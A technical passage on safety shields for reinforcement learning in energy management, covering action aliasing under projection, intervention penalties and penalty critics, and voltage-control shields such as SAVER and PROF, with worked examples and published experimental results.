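Suppose the critic values the present state at −10 euros, the next hour costs 3 euros, and the critic values the state after it at −6.50 euros. With γ = 1, δ is −3 − 6.50 + 10 = 0.50, so the hour went half a euro better than expected. *Generalised advantage estimation* adds up these differences over the following steps, with weights that shrink at a rate set by a number λ between 0 and 1:

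$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Training makes the proposal more likely in that state if the total is positive and less likely if it is negative. Neither formula contains an action, so it makes no difference whether the recorded values are 60 and 50 kW or 45 and 35 kW, and two training runs that start from the same weights stay identical at every update.

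Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is an algorithm of this kind. PPO, which trained the household agents, uses the same estimate, but the proof does not cover it because it limits each update.

### Where the learning signal disappears

Other algorithms use a *deterministic policy*, which outputs a single action for each state, and a critic $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the value of individual actions. The position of the shield matters for these algorithms because action aliasing affects each arrangement in a different place.

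Projection maps proposals of 60 and 50 kW and of 70 and 60 kW to the same point, 45 and 35 kW. It does the same to every other unsafe proposal on the line through that point perpendicular to the limit. An accurate environment-side critic must give all these proposals the same value, so its estimates don't favor those that exceed the limit by less.

A policy-side critic avoids the flat region because it evaluates only executed actions. The signal disappears in the projection instead. The *Jacobian* of the projection is the table of its sensitivities, and for the two batteries it is

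$$\nabla_a \Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

where Φ stands for the projection. If the agent asks for 1 kW more from the first battery, that battery delivers 0.5 kW more and the other 0.5 kW less. If it asks for 1 kW more from both, nothing changes. The matrix has rank one, which means that whatever it multiplies comes out along a single line, here more from one battery and equally less from the other.

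The effect on dispatch can be serious. Suppose each kWh delivered is worth $p$ cents to the site, and the wear costs are again 2 and 6 cents. An extra kWh then gains $p-2$ cents from the first battery and $p-6$ cents from the second. Training multiplies these gains by the Jacobian:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} p-2 \\ p-6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

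The value of the energy cancels out of the update, so the update is the same whether a kWh is worth 10 cents or 1 cent. It correctly shifts output towards the battery with the lower wear cost. But at 1 cent the batteries should stay idle, and the proposals keep adding up to 110 kW while the batteries keep discharging at 80 kW.

Where two limits meet, the projection can also remove the learning signal along each limit. In a navigation example by Markgraf and colleagues, a policy trained this way got stuck at a corner of the safe action set.

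*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* derives the matrix for the general case. When the limits are flat, it equals $NN^\top$, where the columns of $N$ are the directions in which the executed action can move while staying on the limits it touches. The batteries have one such direction, $(1,-1)/\sqrt 2$, which gives the matrix above. Curved limits add a term for their curvature. Leaving the matrix out generally biases the gradient.

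The calculation is therefore correct despite the missing direction. Lowering the total from 110 to 109 kW does not change what the batteries do. Lowering it to 60 kW would, but a gradient describes only small changes.

### Why a worse critic can help

A perfect environment-side critic would give the same update as the policy-side shield, because its slope at the proposed action already includes the effect of the Jacobian. Real critics are neural networks fitted to limited samples, and Markgraf and colleagues argue that the resulting errors can make the problem less severe.

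When a kWh is worth 1 cent, the value within the safe set falls as total output rises towards 80 kW. Beyond 80 kW, it should be flat. A neural network critic tends to round off such a sharp bend, so its estimates may keep falling past the limit, and this slope pushes the proposals back down. The policy-side Jacobian is calculated exactly, so it has no such error. It loses rank whenever a limit is active, however accurate the critic is.

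An inaccurate critic helps only by luck, since it can also slope the wrong way. To show the mechanism in isolation, the researchers fixed one state of a simulated drone, trained a critic for it and let a policy take 50 update steps. Without a shield, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With an environment-side shield, it stopped at an unsafe action, which the shield corrected to one that was safe but not the best. With a policy-side shield, the policy made no progress perpendicular to the safety limit.

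In the navigation example, the best safe action lies on the boundary. The environment-side policy again converged to an unsafe proposal, but this time the shield corrected it to the best safe action. Aliasing does little harm there because the shield maps every proposal on the correct line to that action.

### Which action should get the credit

Könighofer and colleagues advise designers to tie the reward to the action the shield executed, since the agent's original choice did not cause the reward. This is sound for a critic that estimates the value of individual actions, because a record pairing 45 and 35 kW with the resulting reward correctly describes what the batteries did. However, the critic then gets no data on unsafe proposals, so another part of the training has to discourage them.

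For stochastic policies the answer is more subtle. Projection moves every proposal outside the safe set onto its boundary, so the executed actions pile up there, and their probability density has infinite spikes. Training needs the logarithm of a density and cannot use this one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* proves that a mixed rule gives an unbiased gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb E\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; A(s, a^{\text{exec}})\bigr].$$

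The advantage $A$, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average, is computed for the executed action, while the probability is that of the proposed action. The proof replaces the projection with a smooth approximation that never sends two proposals to the same action, so that the executed actions have a density. Changing variables between proposals and executed actions adds a factor to this density that does not depend on the network's weights and therefore drops out of the gradient. The result for true projection follows as the approximation becomes exact.

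In a numerical example, the policy has means of 60 and 50 kW for the two batteries, with a standard deviation of 5 kW for each. It draws 63 and 52 kW, which the shield corrects to 45.5 and 34.5 kW, and the hour goes better than expected. The correct rule evaluates the probability at the drawn action and moves the mean slightly towards 63 and 52 kW. Evaluating it at the executed action would instead pull the mean towards 45.5 and 34.5 kW, and so towards the safe set, about six times as strongly. If the hour had gone worse than expected, the same rule would have pushed the mean away from the safe set just as hard. The size of the correction would obscure the information about whether the action was good.

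The unbiased rule also holds when the shield minimises distance plus another term, as long as that term does not depend on the network's weights. A designer can therefore include battery wear or electricity prices in the correction without biasing this kind of training.

### Charging for corrections

None of these rules tells the agent how far outside the safe set it was. An intervention penalty does. With a weight $w$, the usual choice is

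$$h = w\,\lVert a - a^{\text{exec}} \rVert^2.$$

The penalty is $w(15^2 + 15^2) = 450w$ for proposing 60 and 50 kW and $w(25^2 + 25^2) = 1250w$ for proposing 70 and 60 kW, so it now distinguishes the two proposals. It also pushes towards lower output, and the push grows with the excess. One more kW from either battery adds about $30w$ at the smaller proposal and about $50w$ at the larger one.

With an environment-side shield, the designer subtracts $h$ from the reward, and the critic learns the expected sum of present and future penalties as part of the return. This does not work with a policy-side shield, because the critic still evaluates only executed actions and the gradient passes through the same rank-one matrix, so the penalty has to reach the policy by another path.

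One such path is a *per-sample loss*, an extra term in the policy's training that equals the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions. PROF, a policy-side shield for energy systems, trains with such a term. The term bypasses the critic, but it covers only the present step. Because it falls to zero at the limit, it can bring the 110 kW down to 80 kW but no lower.

Markgraf and colleagues propose a *penalty critic* instead. This is a second critic that evaluates proposals rather than executed actions and estimates the discounted sum of all penalties to come. Its training target is

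$$y_t = w\,\lVert a_t - a_t^{\text{exec}} \rVert^2 + \gamma\, Q^{\text{pen}}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}).$$

The policy follows the ordinary critic's gradient through the projection and subtracts the penalty critic's gradient, which does not pass through the projection. Suppose a safe discharge leaves a battery so low that the shield must correct the next proposed action, which incurs a penalty of $450w$. With γ = 0.9, the penalty critic assigns a discounted penalty of $405w$ to the discharge, while the per-sample loss assigns it none. The policy can therefore learn to stay well inside the safe set when actions near the boundary lead to corrections later.

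### The building and the other test tasks

The building in the energy task has a battery, a heat pump that warms the floor, solar panels and a demand that the agent cannot shift. The agent sets the power of the battery and the heat pump. It observes 23 numbers, which include the battery's charge, two temperatures, and present values and short forecasts of outdoor temperature, solar output, demand and price. The reward is

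$$r = -\,\text{price} \times (P_{\text{battery}} + P_{\text{heat pump}} + P_{\text{demand}} - P_{\text{solar}}) - (T_{\text{indoor}} - T_{\text{target}})^2.$$

The shield keeps the indoor temperature between 18 and 24 °C and also limits the battery's charge and the temperature of the water returning from the floor. In the simple model used here, the battery has no losses and the building buys and sells power at the same price.

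Outdoor temperature acts as a bounded disturbance, so the shield predicts a set of possible next states and checks that the whole set lies inside a safe one. Both sets are zonotopes, which have a centre $c$ and directions $B$ like the household shield's sets but no extra equations. If $c_1$ and $B_1$ describe the predicted set and $c_2$ and $B_2$ the safe one, the first lies inside the second when a matrix Γ and a vector ω exist with

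$$B_1 = B_2\Gamma, \qquad c_2 - c_1 = B_2\,\omega, \qquad \lVert [\,\Gamma \;\; \omega\,] \rVert_\infty \le 1.$$

For indoor temperature alone, the safe range is 21 ± 3 °C. A prediction of 22.5 ± 0.5 °C gives Γ = 0.17 and ω = −0.5, whose magnitudes sum to 0.67, so the shield accepts the action. A prediction of 23.8 ± 0.5 °C gives Γ = 0.17 and ω = −0.93, whose magnitudes sum to 1.10, so the shield rejects the action because the room could reach 24.3 °C, above the 24 °C limit.

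The other three tasks, from control and robotics, are holding a pendulum upright, steadying a drone, and steering a point past three obstacles to a goal. The researchers trained a deterministic policy with TD3, which uses the lower of two critics' estimates to avoid overestimation, and a stochastic policy with A2C. They ran each combination seven times, tested each trained agent on ten random seeds, and tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. They chose the algorithms' other settings for agents without a shield, then kept them fixed.

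### How the agents managed the building

Without any remedy, TD3 earned a mean daily return of −16.11 with the environment-side shield and −26.45 with the policy-side shield (closer to zero is better). The policy-side agent triggered an average of 23 interventions a day, with almost no variation, so it probably proposed an unsafe action at nearly every step. Several of its training runs on the harder tasks never converged.

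The next table gives the mean return for each remedy in the building, with the mean number of interventions per day in brackets.

| Penalty weight | Environment-side, penalty in reward | Policy-side, per-sample loss | Policy-side, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −18.71 (3.1) | −21.60 (16.2) | −14.59 (14.1) |
| 0.5 | −20.02 (0.4) | −15.63 (13.9) | −12.65 (15.1) |
| 1 | −23.06 (0) | −13.57 (15.8) | −14.41 (11.1) |
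| 2 | −20.90 (0) | −18.40 (8.6) | −12.59 (11.7) |

On the environment side, the penalty cut interventions from 17 a day to none, but every weight gave the building agent a lower return than no penalty. A penalty also worsened the agent's performance in a remote wind and diesel microgrid. On the policy side, both remedies improved on the unaided agent at every weight. The penalty critic gave the best results in the table, even though the shield still intervened 11 to 15 times a day. The number of interventions is therefore a poor guide to how well a shielded agent performs.

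In principle, an agent could get the same operating result without a penalty by always proposing exactly what the shield would have executed. This is hard to learn because exploration adds random variation to the proposals, so an agent that operates right at a limit keeps proposing actions that cross it and being penalized. The simplest way to avoid the penalty is to keep a distance from the limit, which in a building means leaving some of the battery or the temperature range unused. This probably explains the lower returns, although the experiment did not test it.

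A2C behaved differently in the same building. At its highest weight, the reward penalty reduced interventions from 17.5 to 2.2 a day and slightly improved the return, from −14.14 to −13.38, though that gain is small compared with the standard deviation of almost 8. The published returns and interventions for the per-sample loss in this building are exactly the same under A2C as under TD3, which looks like a copying error. The A2C results for the penalty critic also differ from those for the reward penalty, although Markgraf and colleagues describe the two as equivalent for A2C and report identical figures in the other tasks.

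### When each remedy works

The TD3 results for the other tasks depend heavily on where the best actions lie. For each remedy, the table gives the highest mean return across the four weights. These returns somewhat overstate how well the remedies work, because the weight was picked after seeing the test results.

| TD3, mean return | Pendulum | Drone | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment-side, no remedy | −11.52 | −49.43 | −34.20 |
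| Environment-side, penalty | −13.23 | −42.81 | −32.73 |
| Policy-side, no remedy | −10.52 | −66.34 | −51.33 |
| Policy-side, per-sample loss | −8.06 | −49.34 | −26.10 |
| Policy-side, penalty critic | −7.47 | −44.34 | −31.02 |

Balancing a pendulum or a drone means staying near a state that is also safe, so the best actions often lie inside the safe set. The penalty critic can reach them, and it did better than the per-sample loss in both tasks. In navigation, an obstacle always stands between the start and the goal, and the shortest route passes close to it. The best safe action is therefore on the boundary of the safe set, where the per-sample loss stops anyway, and the per-sample loss did better in that task. The researchers group the building with the balancing tasks, but note that this depends on whether comfort or electricity cost dominates at the time. Controlling a battery may be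 closer to the navigation case if the operator often wants the full capacity of a connection.

In statistical tests on each of the four tasks, at least one of the two policy-side remedies matched or beat the environment-side shield with a penalty. Which remedy did so varied by task, and a designer would not know in advance which one it would be.

The penalty weight can matter as much as the method. In the pendulum task, raising the environment-side penalty from 0.1 to 2 cut TD3's return from −13.23 to −45.48, although the shield had rarely intervened to begin with. In navigation with A2C, weights of 1 and 2 even increased interventions, from 57 per run without a penalty to 100, and the return fell from −19.46 to −50 or lower.

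Yet A2C also provides the clearest evidence that aliasing is worth correcting. On the pendulum, its reward was −177 without a remedy, with about 170 interventions per run. A reward penalty with a weight of 0.5 improved the reward to −25 and reduced interventions to less than one per run, while the per-sample loss improved the reward to about −7. A stochastic policy escapes aliasing only if it samples some safe actions. If its mean drifts far outside the safe set, almost all the actions it samples are unsafe, and their rewards don't indicate which direction leads back.

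Policy-side training is also slow. Over 10,000 training steps with TD3, it took 3.6 times as long as environment-side training in the navigation task, 6 times as long in the pendulum task, and about 12 times as long in the drone and building tasks. The slowdown is smallest in navigation because the shield only has to check whether one action lies in a given set. In the other tasks it must check that one set lies inside another, so every entry of Γ and ω becomes an extra unknown, and the software must differentiate through all of them. Adding a penalty to an environment-side shield took no measurable extra time.

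Markgraf and colleagues recommend the plain environment-side shield as a baseline, especially where a good penalty weight is hard to find. They recommend the improved policy-side versions where better performance justifies the extra computation. They expect newer differentiable solvers to narrow the gap.

### A penalty that worked: five households

The penalty looks better in an earlier energy management experiment. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Price-Based Demand Response*, Markgraf and Althoff (2023) simulated five households, each with a battery, a heating system and its own agent. The electricity price rose with the households' combined demand, so they could save money by drawing power at different times.

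Each household had its own environment-side shield. At every step, the shield searched for the action closest to the agent's choice that left a feasible plan for the rest of the day, even in the worst case within the forecast's error bounds. The plan also had to leave the battery at least half full at the end of the day. The researchers trained agents with and without a penalty proportional to the shield's correction, in six runs each.

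| | Optimal plan | Shared critic, penalty | Shared critic, no penalty | Separate critics, penalty | Separate critics, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community cost | 6,564 | 6,643 | 6,799 | 6,704 | 6,798 |
| Peak load | 18.4 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 22.5 | 26.4 |
| Corrections | – | 48 | 446 | 98 | 408 |

Without the penalty, agents whose critic used information from all five households during training came within 3.6 per cent of the cost of the optimal plan, which assumes perfect knowledge of the day. With the penalty, they came within 1.2 per cent. The penalty also cut corrections by almost 90 per cent and sped up training.

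Several differences could explain why the penalty helped here and hurt TD3 in the single building. The household agents were trained with versions of PPO, which draws its proposals from a distribution, as does A2C, which the penalty also helped slightly. The evidence here is also narrower, because the agents trained for a single day in January and the table compares only the best model from each kind of training, so it does not show how often a run would turn out well.

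### Moving away from the closest action

A designer can also avoid aliasing by correcting actions differently. *Q-learning* algorithms train only a critic and choose the action with the highest value. Projecting that action has the same drawback as it did with the batteries' wear costs, because the closest safe action may not be the best one.

For this reason, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* recommends searching the safe set directly for the action with the highest value, as Hou and colleagues did for their microgrid. The critic then has to be accurate only inside the safe set.

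Random replacement also helps the agent explore lower outputs. A projection shield reduces every excessive proposal for the two batteries to a total of exactly 80 kW. A shield that draws a random safe action might execute 30 and 20 kW instead, which could teach the agent that lower output is better when energy is worth 1 cent. This may be partly why random replacement earned more reward than projection in the drone experiment by Krasowski and colleagues. Restricting the agent to safe actions removes aliasing, because there are no unsafe proposals to correct, but it also did worse than random replacement in that experiment.

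The benefit of random replacement should depend on which action the training record shows. If it shows the unsafe proposal, the critic learns only the average result of many random substitutes. If it shows the executed action, such as 30 and 20 kW, the critic learns the value of that action. Krasowski and colleagues tested both kinds of record, with and without a penalty. In one set of results, for the soft actor-critic algorithm, the choice of record made no visible difference. The mean reward was −0.08 with either record, for both projection and random replacement, and −0.10 when a penalty was added to the proposal record. This difference is smaller than the standard deviations, which were 0.07 or more.

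## Keeping voltages within limits in distribution networks

A distribution network carries power from a substation to homes and businesses. Its operator must keep the voltage at every connection point, or *node*, within a set range, usually 5 per cent either side of the nominal value. Engineers write voltages as multiples of the nominal value, so this range is written as 0.95 to 1.05. The household and building shields track stored energy and temperature but not voltage, which depends on where in the network power enters and leaves.

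### Why solar panels raise the voltage

Voltage normally falls along a cable as power flows away from the substation. When rooftop panels produce more than the nearby houses use, the surplus flows back towards the substation, and the voltage rises with distance from it. Qu, Ma and Wu (2024) write in *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* that voltages can exceed 1.05 per unit around midday, when solar output is high, and drop below 0.95 per unit at night, when demand is heavy.

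For a single cable, a simple formula gives the approximate voltage at the far end:

$$V_{\text{end}} \approx V_{\text{start}} + \frac{R\,P + X\,Q}{V_{\text{nom}}^2}.$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the active and reactive power fed in at the far end, and $R$ and $X$ are the cable's resistance and reactance. On a 400-volt cable with a resistance of 0.08 ohms and a reactance of 0.032 ohms, each kilowatt raises the voltage by 0.0005, and each kvar, the unit of reactive power, raises it by 0.0002. A solar surplus of 120 kW therefore raises the voltage at the far end from 1.00 to 1.06.

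The inverter, which converts the panels' direct current to alternating current, can also inject or absorb reactive power. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) represents absorption as a negative action, which makes $Q$ negative in the formula. Absorbing 50 kvar brings the voltage back to 1.05 without reducing solar output, whereas the same correction through active power would require cutting 20 kW. But the absorption makes the cable carry about 8 per cent more current and lose about 17 per cent more energy as heat. The inverter must also stay within its rating $S$, so $P^2 + Q^2 \le S^2$. A 130 kVA inverter delivering 120 kW can therefore absorb at most 50 kvar.

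### From power-flow equations to linear limits

The full equations for a network multiply voltages by each other. Software usually solves them by improving a guess until power balances at every node, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) explain in the supplement to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*. A projection shield can't use these equations in a quadratic program, so it needs a linear approximation.

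Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *SAVER*, derive one for networks that branch out from the substation without forming loops. For a line from node $i$ to node $j$, the exact relation is

$$u_j = u_i - 2(r\,p + x\,q) + (r^2 + x^2)\,\frac{p^2+q^2}{u_i},$$

where $u$ is the square of the voltage, $p$ and $q$ are the active and reactive power entering the line at node $i$, and $r$ and $x$ are its resistance and reactance. The approximation ignores line losses, which removes the last term. Since all voltages are close to 1, it also replaces the difference between two squared voltages with twice the difference between the voltages. Combining all the lines gives

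$$\mathbf v = \mathbf v_0 + \mathbf R\,\mathbf p + \mathbf X\,\mathbf q,$$

where $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf q$ now list the power injected at each node, and $\mathbf v_0$ is the voltage at the substation. Each entry of $\mathbf X$ is a sensitivity, the change in one node's voltage per unit of reactive power at another. It equals the reactance of the stretch of line that the two nodes share on their way to the substation. An inverter halfway along the example cable therefore has half as much effect on the far end as an inverter at the far end itself.

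The shield then searches for the reactive powers closest to the agent's proposal that keep every voltage between 0.95 and 1.05. The linear model ignores losses, so it slightly overestimates voltages. This makes the shield cautious at noon, but at night it could approve an action that leaves a node just below 0.95.

### Sensitivities learned from data

An operator who does not know the line parameters can estimate the sensitivities from measurements. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, developed such a method for physical systems such as robots and data-centre cooling. They predict each quantity that has a limit, such as a temperature, with

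$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

Here $c(s)$ is the present value, $c(s')$ is the value after the action, and $g(s)$ is the vector of sensitivities. A neural network calculates the sensitivities from the state, so they can differ between noon and evening, but the prediction stays linear in the action. When the action is zero, the predicted value equals the present value, so in voltage control $a$ has to be the change in each inverter's set point.

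The neural network can learn from records of single steps taken by any controller. Dalal and colleagues generated theirs from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending an episode whenever a limit was broken. A grid operator could hardly test random set points on a grid that serves customers, so it would need a simulator or old records in which the set points varied enough to show their effect.

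If no more than one limit is active, the projection has an exact solution that needs no solver:

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{g^\top a + c(s) - C}{g^\top g}\right), \qquad a^{\text{exec}} = a - \lambda\, g,$$

where $C$ is the limit. Suppose the voltage at the end of the cable is 1.06, the limit is 1.05, and the agent proposes no change. With an estimated sensitivity of 0.0002 per kvar, λ is 0.01 / 0.0002² = 250,000, and the shield absorbs 50 kvar. If a second inverter halfway along the cable can help, the formula takes 40 kvar from the inverter at the end and 20 from the other. It asks more of the inverter that has more effect.

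In Dalal and colleagues' experiments, an object had to stay away from several boundaries, and usually only one was close. In an electricity network, several nodes can reach their voltage limits at once. According to Chen, Shi and colleagues, an earlier projection for voltage control by Kou, Liang and colleagues (2020) works only when a single node is at its limit. *SAVER* solves the full quadratic program instead, so it can handle any number of limits reached at once.

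### When the sensitivity is wrong

If the true sensitivity in the example is 0.00015 per kvar, absorbing 50 kvar lowers the voltage by only 0.0075, to 1.0525. This is still above the limit, although the shield calculated exactly 1.05. Projection usually places the predicted voltage right on the limit, so even a small error in the wrong direction causes a violation.

The shield can measure the voltage again and repeat the correction. It then absorbs another 12.5 kvar, which brings the voltage to 1.0506, and each further round removes three-quarters of the remaining excess. Repeating the correction is good enough where a limit allows brief excursions, but it does not enforce a hard constraint.

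To enforce a voltage limit, the shield needs a margin. If the operator knows that the prediction is off by at most 0.0034, the shield can aim for 1.0466 instead of 1.05. The inverter then absorbs 67 kvar, and the true voltage ends just below 1.05. If the prediction was correct, however, the inverter absorbs 17 kvar more than necessary.

Sensitivities also change when the operator reconfigures the network. Opening one switch and closing another can supply a street through a different line, which makes the old sensitivity matrix wrong. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *KAN-Enhanced Graph Learning for Active Voltage Control in Dynamic Power Systems*, give their agents the network's current layout and report robust control on networks with 33 and 141 nodes. Their method has no shield, but a shield would need the same information. *Active Distribution Network Scheduling Based on Safe Deep Reinforcement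 Learning* (2025) proposes learning the relation between reactive power and voltage from data, which avoids the need for line parameters, but the problem of bounding the error remains.

### Testing a projection on 13 nodes

*SAVER* adds the projection to an agent trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which, like TD3, learns a deterministic policy. The test system is the IEEE 13-bus feeder, a standard model of a small distribution network, with a nominal voltage of 12 kV. The controller adjusts the inverters every six seconds, and its reward favours voltages near nominal and low use of reactive power. Chen, Shi and colleagues compared the agent with a simple linear control rule and a DDPG agent without the projection. They calculated the resulting voltages with the full power-flow equations, so the test includes the error of the linear model.

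| | Linear rule | Agent alone | Agent with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltages outside the limits | 9.96% | 10.82% | 0.01% |
| Average reactive power (kvar) | 1.968 | 1.543 | 1.829 |
| Computing time (milliseconds) | 9.0 | 8.9 | 19.2 |

The agent alone used the least reactive power, but around noon more than half of the nodes exceeded the upper voltage limit. The shield used 19 per cent more reactive power to bring them back below it. It also roughly doubled the computing time, but this hardly matters with six seconds between decisions.

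The 0.01 per cent violation rate comes from only one day of data. The test used 14,420 samples at six-second intervals, so the rate amounts to one or two samples. Chen, Shi and colleagues attribute these violations either to the linear model or to situations in which reactive power alone could not keep the voltages within limits. They leave margins for model error to future work, so the guarantee they claim holds only if the linear model is accurate and a safe action exists. Their projection formula also omits the inverters' own limits, which the experiment enforces separately. If one of those limits reduces a correction, the voltage can remain too high.

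### Training through the projection

PROF, the policy-side shield with the per-sample loss, includes a margin for model error from the start (Chen, Donti and colleagues, 2021, *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*).

The researchers also tested PROF on the larger IEEE 37-bus feeder, with 21 solar installations and a week of measurements from a neighbourhood in Rancho Cordova, California. The controller set active and reactive power once a second, or 604,800 times over the week. The objective was to waste as little solar energy as possible. The projection enforced the voltage limits and each inverter's rating, which is a circular limit rather than a linear one but is still convex. The linear grid model had a known error bound, so the researchers could narrow the permitted voltage range enough to cover the error.

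PROF kept every voltage within limits all week, even at the start, when its neural network had random weights. It wasted a lot of solar energy on the first morning, but after a day it performed almost as well as the best possible controller using the same linear model.

PROF was compared with Volt/Var control, a standard rule by which each inverter adjusts its reactive power according to the voltage it measures. This rule wasted no solar energy, because it never reduces active power, but voltages exceeded the limit 22.3 per cent of the time, mostly around noon. An optimisation with the full power-flow equations wasted less solar energy than PROF because it could run voltages up to 1.05 per unit. However, it took 1.02 seconds per decision on a laptop, longer than the one-second control step. PROF took 4.5 milliseconds for the neural network and 8.6 milliseconds for the projection. Some designs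 remove the solver for cases where even a few milliseconds matter.

The inverter test did not compare the agent with one trained in another way, so it does not show whether training through the projection was worthwhile. The second experiment included that comparison. It simulated a 600-square-metre space heated by warm water at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Every 15 minutes, the agent set the water temperature to use as little heat as possible while keeping the room between 21.9 and 25.5 °C during occupied hours. The agent first imitated a simple controller, then continued learning on weather data from the first three months of 2017.

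| Controller | Heating demand (kW, as published) |
|---|---|
| Existing controller | 43,709 |
| Projection, no further learning | 37,938 |
| Projection, no gradients through it | 36,068 ± 2,187 |
| Gnu-RL, an earlier learning controller | 34,687 |
| PROF | 33,271 ± 1,862 |

Passing gradients through the projection reduced demand by about 8 per cent compared with learning without them. PROF also used 4 per cent less than Gnu-RL, but this difference is smaller than the variation between PROF's five training runs.

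The projection covered the next three hours. From the first day, it made the controller warm the room before people arrived, which the controller it had imitated did not do. On some very cold mornings, the temperature still fell below the limit despite three hours of full heating.

### When each inverter sees only its own zone

PROF corrects all 21 inverters together, which requires measurements from the whole network and a fast connection to every inverter. Coordination is much harder with local measurements only. In the cable example, the shield took 40 kvar from the inverter at the end and 20 kvar from the one halfway along. Using only its own measurements, the halfway inverter might detect a harmless voltage of 1.03 and not act. If the end inverter can absorb only 40 kvar, the voltage at the end then stays at 1.052.

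*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Safety Layer for Active Voltage Control* (Shi, Feng and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate agent for each inverter, and each agent sees only its own zone of the grid. A central shield collects all the agents' observations and proposed actions. A neural network predicts the voltage at every node one step ahead. If any prediction is outside the limits, the shield linearises the neural network around the proposed actions and solves a quadratic program for a small correction to them. The method needs no line parameters or map of the grid, but it needs a central connection to every agent.

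Shi and colleagues also prepare the agents to work without that connection, in two ways. The first penalizes the difference between an agent's action distribution before and after correction during training. The second gives each agent an extra neural network that learns to reproduce the shield's corrections from local observations. They tested both in a simulator by Wang and colleagues. The central shield kept voltages within limits more often in every scenario, while the local methods helped only in some.

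Agents with the extra network sometimes chose safer actions than the central shield. This is possible because the shield corrects voltages only as far as the predicted limit, so a prediction error can leave the true voltage outside the limit. But without the central shield, nothing checks the combined effect of the agents' actions. An agent halfway along the cable can read 1.03 whether the far end is at 1.04 or 1.06, yet it would have to act differently in the two cases. A strict guarantee from local measurements would require each inverter to prepare for the worst its neighbours might do, which would often waste capacity.

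Qu and colleagues object that this shield accounts for only the next step and does not try to reduce power losses. They instead use a Lagrangian method, which lets agents act on local observations but only discourages violations. A critic estimates long-term violations and guides the policy, while a separate network estimates the next step's violation and sets the penalty weight. They keep the two estimates separate because errors in the long-term estimate could make the agents appear safer than they are.

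### When no action meets every limit

An inverter's current reactive power does not limit what it can do a minute later, so a voltage shield rarely has the problem that ramp rates create, where an earlier action leaves no safe action later. It can still run out of safe actions when sunshine or demand changes. In the example, with the lower true sensitivity of 0.00015, the inverter must absorb 67 kvar, but with a 130 kVA rating it can absorb only 50 kvar while delivering 120 kW, so the quadratic program has no solution.

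Allowing the shield to reduce active power often solves this. If the inverter cuts its output from 120 to 117 kW, it can absorb 56.7 kvar, and together the changes bring the voltage down to 1.05. This is an advantage of PROF over *SAVER*, which controls only reactive power. However, reducing solar output does not help when voltages are too low at night.

To get an answer in every case, a designer can add *slack variables*, which let the solver exceed a limit at a price. For the upper limit, the shield solves

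$$\min_{\mathbf q,\ \boldsymbol\xi \ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert \mathbf q - \mathbf q^{\text{prop}}\rVert^2 + \rho\sum_j \xi_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf v_0 + \mathbf R\mathbf p + \mathbf X\mathbf q \le 1.05 + \boldsymbol\xi.$$

Each $\xi_j$ is the amount by which node $j$ may exceed its upper voltage limit, and ρ is the penalty per unit of excess. Slack for the lower limit works the same way, but the inverters' physical limits remain strict.

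How strictly the shield enforces the voltage limit depends on λ, the penalty on slack. In the original example, the shield absorbs the full 50 kvar and uses no slack when λ is above a threshold of 250,000. At a λ of 100,000, it absorbs only 20 kvar and leaves the voltage at 1.056, even though a safe action exists. Halving the sensitivity quadruples the threshold, so a penalty that works at one node may be too low at another.

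Some designers penalize the square of the slack to keep any single violation small, but no finite weight on a squared penalty fully enforces the limit. If the added term is $\tfrac12\rho\,\xi^2$ with ρ = 10⁹, the shield in the example absorbs 48.8 kvar and leaves the voltage at 1.0502 per unit.

If the linear penalty on violations is high enough, the shield breaks a limit only when no action is safe according to its model. A safer way to get the same result is to first find the smallest possible total violation, and then find the action closest to the agent's proposal that achieves it. With either method, a non-zero slack can trigger a fallback policy, such as disconnecting some solar panels or customers.

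Dalal and colleagues tried a similar penalty on violations with a general neural network in place of the linear model. This corrected unsafe actions, but each correction required a slow numerical search that could settle on a poor solution, and each limit needed its own penalty. They therefore preferred the linear model.

### Using corrections to train a safer policy

*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) uses corrections during training so that the policy depends less on them afterwards. The method is called human-interactive Lagrangian soft actor-critic (HI-LSAC). The "human" is a program that imitates a grid operator.

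The program tests each proposed action in a power-flow simulation before executing it. If a voltage would break a limit, it first tries switching capacitor banks, which supply reactive power in fixed steps. If that isn't enough, it adjusts the batteries' reactive power and then their active power. To size each adjustment, it simulates a small increase and a small decrease, calculates the voltage's sensitivity from the difference, and divides the remaining voltage error by that sensitivity. It repeats this until the violation disappears or it reaches a maximum number of attempts. If a violation remains, it tries further actions across the network and keeps the one that reduces the violation most. Like a shield with slack variables, it always returns an action, though that action may still be unsafe.

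The agent learns from both the rejected action and the corrected one. The simulation provides the rejected action's result, so the training record can include it without harm to the grid. The rejected action receives a lower reward than the corrected one, with an extra deduction that grows with the size of the violation. This addresses action aliasing because two unsafe actions with the same correction can now receive different rewards. Training also includes a Lagrangian penalty and a loss that pulls the policy towards the corrected actions.

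Akter and Nazaripouya then switched off all corrections and tested the trained policies on a modified 13-bus feeder, using 50 random load profiles with 24 decisions each.

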